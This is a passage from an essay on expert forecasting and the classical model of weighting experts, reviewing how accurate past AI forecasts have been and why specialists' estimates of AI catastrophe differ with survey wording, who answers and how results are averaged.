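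Performance weighting outperformed equal weighting because its distributions were narrower, not because they were better calibrated. In the larger set, its average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting, but its distributions were considerably more informative. That trade-off suits someone who has to choose the height of a sea wall and can't use a very wide range. Someone who mainly wants to avoid an unpleasant surprise might prefer equal weights.

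These comparisons still used the method's own scores. Eggstaff and colleagues also checked how close the panel's median came to the truth, and the performance-weighted median was closer in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions came from splitting the seed questions of 62 studies in every possible way, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

Earlier checks had given mixed results. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested the panel on the removed question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage, but it disappeared when they extended the analysis to 40.

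Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert thinks a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another thinks 20%, and the coin has landed heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, so their combined estimate is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour heads, and the expert who said 80% gets four times the other's weight. The combined estimate for tails falls to 32%, and the analyst then tests it against the tail that was removed. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the panel looks worse than it is in both cases.

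#### Too few questions

A more serious problem is that most studies have only about ten seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's argument that this is too few to determine whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. No expert will answer that many questions. The test can still identify an expert as overconfident as Ana, but it can't reliably rank two experts who are both fairly good.

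The weights given to experts can therefore depend on which seed questions the analyst asks. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, and there are 560 ways to choose 13 of those questions to set the weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 versions, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that the comparisons support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

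Seed questions may also provide less information than the same number of independent questions. Analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years, and one unexpected event can affect all the correct answers. If a drought raises the prices of wheat, maize and rice, an expert who did not foresee the drought will estimate all three too low, although she made only one mistake. In simulations, Calleo found that a test meant to reject 5% of calibrated experts could reject up to 68% of them when the questions were related in this way. In three real studies in the social sciences, 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

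With so few seed questions, the differences between experts could be mostly luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration score should have been in the top 5% of the shuffled results in about 2.5 of the 49 studies. That happened in 20, so some experts really were better at answering the seed questions. But they might not do better on the next set. For example, if a drought has raised every price in the test, an expert who habitually guesses high will look consistently good, but only until the drought ends.

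### Seed questions for a risk nobody has seen

Seed questions show how well an expert answers similar questions. Colson and Cooke note in *Expert Elicitation* (2018) that organisations turn to experts because other data don't exist, which also makes the experts' answers hard to check. Some seed questions closely resemble the target question. An expert who knows how often ground beef contained salmonella in 2016 can probably estimate it for 2017. Questions about past food prices are a fair test of how well an expert can forecast next year's prices, but a weaker test for prices after Brexit, because Britain had never left the European Union before.

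Seed questions are also a poor test of very small probabilities. A calibrated expert who gives 90% ranges for ten questions should expect one true value to fall outside her ranges. To check whether the harms she calls "one in 10,000" happen that rarely, an analyst would need tens of thousands of questions, but experts in the classical model usually answer fewer than 20.

If an expert's 90% ranges miss the true value six times out of ten on a test of ordinary questions in her own field, we should not trust a narrow range from her on a harder question. Good test results are less informative, because the harder question may need knowledge that the test did not cover.

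For BSE, an analyst could have set seed questions about monthly cases in cattle or scrapie in laboratory mice. To show that experts who did well on these would also judge the risk to people well, the analyst would have needed past forecasts of whether similar cattle diseases would spread to humans, and records of whether they did, but with that evidence BSE would not have been an unfamiliar risk.

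## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

No catastrophe from advanced AI has happened, so nobody can score forecasts of one. But people have made checkable forecasts about AI since the 1950s, and enough time has passed to check dozens of the recent ones. Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Earlier forecasts, and some recent ones about AI at work, overestimated what AI would do.

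In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 39 years later.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Most of the dates had not arrived, so they looked for signs of expertise by comparing experts' dates with other people's. The dates looked similar, though they should have differed if experts knew something about when such machines would come. More than a third of all the predictors chose a date 15 to 25 years ahead, and predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. However, these were mostly single dates that people had chosen to publish, and they are hard to score without probabilities.

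### The 2022 tournament

Better evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 forecasting questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known. Those 38 tested superforecasters over periods of up to three years, longer than in the tournaments that had established their reputation.

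On those 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own domain were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

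The two groups differed more on AI. Four questions were about tests that AI systems later did very well on, and the table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
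| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than four. A single surprise of average size favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. The experts did not do well either, since they gave each result less than a 50% chance.

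Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating how fast it would progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

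The experts' forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. People who work on a technology may expect more from it, which could explain both results. High expectations make forecasts more accurate when the technology advances quickly and less accurate when it stalls. If so, the experts' better forecasts about AI are weaker evidence of superior knowledge than they seem.

Two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that continued the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Many of the 38 questions suited these rules because they asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change in scores on the MATH benchmark, however, would have been very inaccurate.

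Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than the difference between experts and superforecasters. There was weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than assuming no change, but they were no more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

### A panel that answers every month

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Since the summer of 2025, LEAP has regularly asked AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts about AI. Few of the forecasts can be checked yet, but AI systems have already exceeded some of them.

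In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

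That result comes from a set of only 15 problems, according to a note under the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. A model that can solve 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20, and when several models try several sets of problems, one of them will eventually score that well by luck. The experts probably underestimated progress here, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

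A forecast from spring 2026 had a similar result. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates each model's "80% time horizon". This is the length of software task that the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. When LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

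On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median forecast in less than three weeks, and a small further gain in the remaining seven months would be enough to reach the other two median forecasts.

This time superforecasters expected the fastest progress, forecasting a horizon of eight hours by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. They may have learned from their earlier misses. In the same survey, participants repeated a forecast from nine months earlier of how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity ranks 8 and agriculture 9. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' rose nearly twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

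Forecasters have more than once misjudged AI progress on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had scored 24%. That was already higher than the median forecast, among people who responded before the announcement, for the best score at the end of 2025, according to *how 2025 ai forecasts fared so far*. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, later measured about 10% for the version of o3 that the public could use. But the best score by the end of 2025 was 40%, so the median forecast was too low whichever o3 result is used.

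Forecasts like these can be proved too low before they come due, but not too high. A record score never goes down, so once a model passes 14%, a forecast of 14% has been proved too low. A forecast of 80% for the same date can't be proved too high until that date arrives. Any count of AI forecasts taken before they come due will therefore overstate the share that are too low. The LEAP forecasts that AI has already overtaken were still too low, but the panel's full record may turn out to be less one-sided than it looks now.

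### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and sits on the LEAP panel, argued in a March 2025 article that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. Critics told him he had fallen for company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his own and other people's forecasts. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Advances that company leaders promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

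His formal forecasts, from August 2025 onwards, covered five subjects:

| Subject | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | 6 hours | Over 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion a year | OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026 |
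| Share of work tasks done with AI | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |

(His figure for LiveCodeBench Pro is higher than the institute's 33%, but both are well above what the panel expected.)

By Todd's count, three of the five outcomes fell within the ranges he had forecast, and on the other two he had expected much slower progress than occurred. That result is about right if he was giving 50% ranges, but if he was giving 90% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more out of five only about 8% of the time.

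He gives two reasons for his errors, and they probably apply to other forecasters too. First, AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. Second, he misread how test scores grow. Suppose a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%. A forecaster who expects it to gain two more points each period will predict 10% after three more periods, while one who expects it to keep doubling will predict 32%.

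Todd is unusually open about his mistakes, but he chose what to score. He also argued in 2025 that AI was moving fast, and finding that he underestimated its pace makes that argument look better. Bias is less of a concern for his formal forecasts, because LEAP wrote the questions. For the others, including a list from his 2025 article that he calls informal, he had to decide what counted as on track.

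How accurate AI forecasts look depends on which ones are chosen. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026 it had graded five, four of them as misses. The misses included forecasts that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 (Dario Amodei of Anthropic), that AI agents would join the workforce that year (Sam Altman of OpenAI), and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk). The one hit was the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

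Todd's list consists mostly of forecasts about test scores and revenue, while the website mostly collects bold claims by famous people, who get attention for making them. Both lists have too few forecasts to establish whether people in general expect too much or too little from AI. A fair test would require someone to write the questions in advance and score every one, as the 2022 tournament did.

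Even people known for aggressive forecasts have been surprised. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario. But METR recently estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which they called very unexpected. The five-month figure is very uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

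### Thirty years early in mathematics

LEAP's experts are a few hundred people who agreed to forecast regularly. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed a much larger part of the field four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, although the researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, explains that the group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

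One question was when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. Companies and researchers have since claimed several results that would meet or come close to that description, and other people have checked some far more thoroughly than others.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that a week later human researchers adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, which is good evidence that they understood and accepted the argument. However, the unit distance problem was less famous than the Millennium Prize Problems.

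On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but find it very hard to read. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

A month later OpenAI claimed solutions to at least 372 more long-standing problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of these came with code that guarantees the logic is consistent. OpenAI had given its agents 4,000 problems and has not released data on which ones they failed to solve. If all 372 solutions hold up, the agents solved about 9% of the problems.

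The most recent and largest claim is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Anthropic's Claude and published it on 20 November. According to the business site Inc. Russia, the original had more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The site also reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT completed a series of independent technical checks a week later, and that all the main ones succeeded. The Clay institute had not recognised the proof by then. A check in Lean can show that a conclusion follows, but people still have to confirm that the statement proved is the one mathematicians meant. Alpöge's part in the work also makes this a less clear case of AI solving a problem than the other three.

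If the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, AI reached the milestone less than two years after a survey whose median answer was 30 years. But someone who gives an event an even chance of happening within 30 years, with the same chance each year until it happens, gives it about a 4% chance of happening in the first 21 months. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, and people remember this one because it was such a surprise. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

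The researchers seem to have done better on more ordinary tasks. In the October 2023 survey (Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025), 2,778 researchers considered two such tasks, building a payment-processing website and fine-tuning a language model (adapting it with extra training). They gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do each by 2028. Current coding agents can plausibly do both, which would mean the forecasts were at worst a little too slow.

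Researchers in the same surveys estimated when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, their revisions should cancel out on average, because anyone who expects to move her date earlier next year should move it now. The median moved earlier all three times, but three changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, so this is only weak evidence that researchers have been reacting too slowly to new evidence.

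A more serious problem is that the forecasts seem inconsistent with each other. AI Impacts also asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, and the latest median was 2098, 56 years after the date for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to see what would prevent full automation for another half century. AI Impacts is not sure why the gap is so large, but thinks differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. If a change of wording can move an answer by 56 years, the five-year difference between the last two surveys does not mean much.

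### Virologists and o3

Experts in biosecurity and biology made a similar mistake about AI. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 of these experts and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). It asked them when an AI system would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems, and most expected this to happen after 2030. Tests that the institute then ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, suggested that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could already do it.

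The question required knowledge of both biology and AI. The biologists knew how hard the test was for people, but that was little help in predicting how soon an AI system would pass it. They expected this to happen in the 2030s, but it happened within months of their answers. The error mattered because they had also said that a system this capable would make a man-made epidemic several times more likely, so by their own estimate the risk rose years earlier than they expected.

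The o3 result showed that the forecast about the written test was wrong. It did not show that the model could make a novice as useful as a virologist, because someone can know why an experiment failed and still lack the manual skill to repeat it in a laboratory.

### The radiologists who kept their jobs

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

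AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, and hospitals use it, but they also kept hiring radiologists. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton was among the people best placed to judge whether neural networks would learn to read images. But whether medical schools should stop training radiologists also depends on the rest of a radiologist's work, including advising other doctors, deciding which scans a patient needs and performing some procedures. It depends, too, on who is liable for a missed tumour and how many more scans doctors will order if reading them gets cheaper. Hinton had no special knowledge of these questions. He would have stayed within his own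 field if he had said, "If reading images were the whole job, AI would take it over within ten years."

Expecting too much of AI can also do harm. If medical schools had followed his advice, patients would now be waiting longer for their scans.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial to find out how much AI helped experienced programmers. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of the time.

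METR also asked for forecasts. The table shows what they imply for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Who | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts | 62 minutes |
| The developers, before the trial | 76 minutes |
| The developers, after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

Everyone expected AI to save time, but it made the tasks take longer. The developers, who knew the work best, made the smallest error, but even after finishing they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. The tasks gave them plenty of experience but almost no useful feedback, because a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never finds out how long the other way would have taken. Waiting for AI to write code may also feel easier than writing it, and people can mistake an easier task for a faster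 one.

METR's trial had only sixteen developers, and its 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The developers knew their projects so well that AI could give them little new information, and more than half had never used Cursor. The trial is strong evidence that people misjudge how much AI is helping them, but much weaker evidence about programmers in general, and it is now out of date.

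Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and it reported the results in February 2026. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers had refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. AI presumably helps most on those tasks.

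So the returning developers may by then have been saving nearly as much time as they had predicted for early 2025. Their forecast was badly wrong for the tools they had, but perhaps only about a year early, much like the company leaders' promises in Todd's account.

### Better at tests, slower at work?

These cases suggest that people underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how soon it will change how people work. Forecasters underestimated AI's abilities on the benchmarks, the mathematics and the virology test, while Hinton's prediction about radiologists, the predictions by METR's programmers and Altman's prediction about agents overestimated how soon work would change.

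The use of AI at work and the revenue of AI companies have both grown faster than forecasters expected. Todd reports that most forecasters thought people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. These figures show that companies have adopted AI tools, though the tools may be doing them little good.

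Forecasters were also right about some slow effects. Most, including Todd, expected no large change in employment or economic growth by now, and Todd says there hasn't been one. Other forecasts overestimated AI's capabilities, including Simon and Newell's 1958 forecast about chess and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

A narrower version of the rule holds up better. Forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise and how much people would use and pay for it. They have expected too much too soon when they assumed that a system that does part of a skilled job well would soon replace the worker or make her much faster. METR estimates that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's research, which may turn out to be an exception even to this narrower rule.

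Flaws in the tests may explain some of the apparent underestimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models, warns that test questions often leak into training data, which raises scores without making models more capable. Leaks can't explain proofs of previously unproved theorems, so the surprise in mathematics is better evidence of underestimation than a surprise on an old exam. The report also says that leading benchmarks often reach their maximum within two years, so a five-year benchmark forecast that assumes steady progress is likely to underestimate how quickly scores will rise.

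Sarma and colleagues also conclude that the field lacks resolved forecasts to test calibration. The 38 questions from 2022 are a start, but accuracy on them was almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of long-term risk. Nearly all the recent underestimates come from a single boom in language models, just as all four of the Covid forecasts Recchia and colleagues collected concerned one pandemic. A forecaster who has learned since 2022 to move every AI date earlier has learned the right lesson for this boom, but the same habit would have made Simon and Newell's 1958 forecast even worse.

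## Why specialists disagree about catastrophe from AI

Forecasters disagree much more about catastrophe than about test scores. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on short-term questions but gave very different odds of human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports a median of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were about 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

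The two groups differed most on AI in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was almost as large for nuclear war. The AI experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. For nuclear war, experts put the chance of extinction at 0.55% and superforecasters put it at 0.074%. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, so much of the disagreement may have little to do with AI in particular.

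### The main estimates

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts. In 2023 it asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the newest edition, which researchers answered in December 2024.

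In May and June 2026, the LEAP panel considered a less extreme event, in which AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Who answered | What AI would cause | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
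| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | About 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Deaths of over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Deaths of over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |

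These figures cover different outcomes. An AI takeover that left everyone alive could count as disempowerment but not as extinction. A catastrophe that killed a billion people would count for LEAP, even though about seven billion would survive.

People inside AI companies have given some of the highest estimates. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that both companies were racing to build systems they could not control. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, agreed that the danger was real and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google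 DeepMind, said about 50%, but gave no timeframe in the cited statement. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Forecasters disagree much less about smaller disasters. LEAP asked how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. So superforecasters think AI will probably cause a disaster of this size, but they doubt that it will kill everyone this century.

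Specialists' risk estimates depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 risk specialists about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They used a three-round Delphi study, in which participants could see each other's answers and reasons. On average, the specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic" harm within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. The 2022 tournament, by contrast, set its threshold at about 800 million deaths, and its estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

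Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks into a single probability, because the risks overlap and probably depend on each other. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues also say that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

### How the question changes the answer

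The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. People asked for a percentage gave a median answer of 5%. People asked to answer in the form "one in so many", with examples of rare events such as being struck by lightning, gave a median of about one in 15 million, which is about 750,000 times lower.

Experts would probably be less easily swayed. One of the institute's staff pointed out, in a personal capacity, that most experts in the tournament had already formed a view and that superforecasters are used to probabilities. But the effect on the public was so large that even a thousandth of it, a factor of 750, would reduce the AI experts' 3% to 0.004%.

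The AI Impacts surveys have a smaller inconsistency. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's methods, and the medians for four versions of the 2023 question were similar, at 5% for three and 10% for the other. The version with the 10% median, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. This is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Fewer people answered the narrower question, which may explain part of the difference, but mentioning a specific cause probably also made the danger easier to imagine.

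Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found larger effects in the same survey's questions about dates. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 20 years. It asked the other half for the probability that this would happen within 20 years, and the median answer was 30%. Two random halves should have similar beliefs, so the second median should have been 50%.

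Adamczewski's results show that wording can affect AI researchers' forecasts even on timing, a question closer to their own work than extinction. He did not analyse estimates of extinction, so how much wording affects those remains unclear from his results.

Organisations can also misreport what they asked. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute first announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. The experts had been asked to forecast what share of panellists would later choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. Readers pointed out the error, and in late 2025 the institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

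An expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23 panellists in 100 to misjudge it as rapid. She would answer 23%, although her own probability of rapid progress is zero. This difference also matters for LEAP's later estimates of catastrophe, which are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Combining them into one figure requires knowing how likely each scenario is, and the panel's answers do not provide those probabilities.

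### Who answers, and how analysts summarise them

Surveys about AI catastrophe attract people who already think about it. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement have worried about AI for years. The experts were also more likely to drop out (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which is plausible but untested.

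The Delphi study has a similar problem. Some of its 272 specialists nominated themselves through a public form, and only 163 of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so the people estimating each danger had chosen to study it.

Selection could have an even stronger effect at public events. Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a Harvard talk that Soares gave about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median in 2023. People who choose to attend a talk about such a book are probably more worried about AI than most. But Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded, which may explain part of the difference,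 as may the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

It is harder to tell which way selection biases surveys of AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues say that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These optimists could give higher estimates of danger if they expect more powerful systems, or lower estimates if they expect researchers to solve the problems. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone may also refuse to work on it.

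The choice of average also matters. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high probabilities. Someone could accurately quote the mean to alarm people or the median to reassure them.

The median can also jump when opinion has barely moved, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Across three versions of the question in the newest survey, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If about two dozen of those who said 10% had said 5%, the overall median would have been below 10%. The rise in the headline median from 5% to 10% therefore probably exaggerates the change in opinion. On the general question, the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

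Neither average shows how much people disagree. Adamczewski combined the survey's questions about tasks and occupations to estimate when machines could do all human work. The median researcher gave this a 20% chance by 2048, but a quarter gave it less than 1% and another quarter more than 60%. He recommends publishing that range along with the average. In the newest survey, about half of the researchers gave catastrophe less than a 10% chance, and 26% gave it at least 25%.

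### Months of argument

The 2022 tournament paid people for persuading each other, but few of them changed their minds between June and October. Several participants later blamed the format, because they had to read hurried notes from people they knew only by username and often waited more than a week for a reply.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and more contact. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The researchers recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were all domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

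The two groups estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Losing control to AI counted only if it led to one of these outcomes.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By the end, both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of their disagreement. The sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. That fall was only partly due to the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so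 because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

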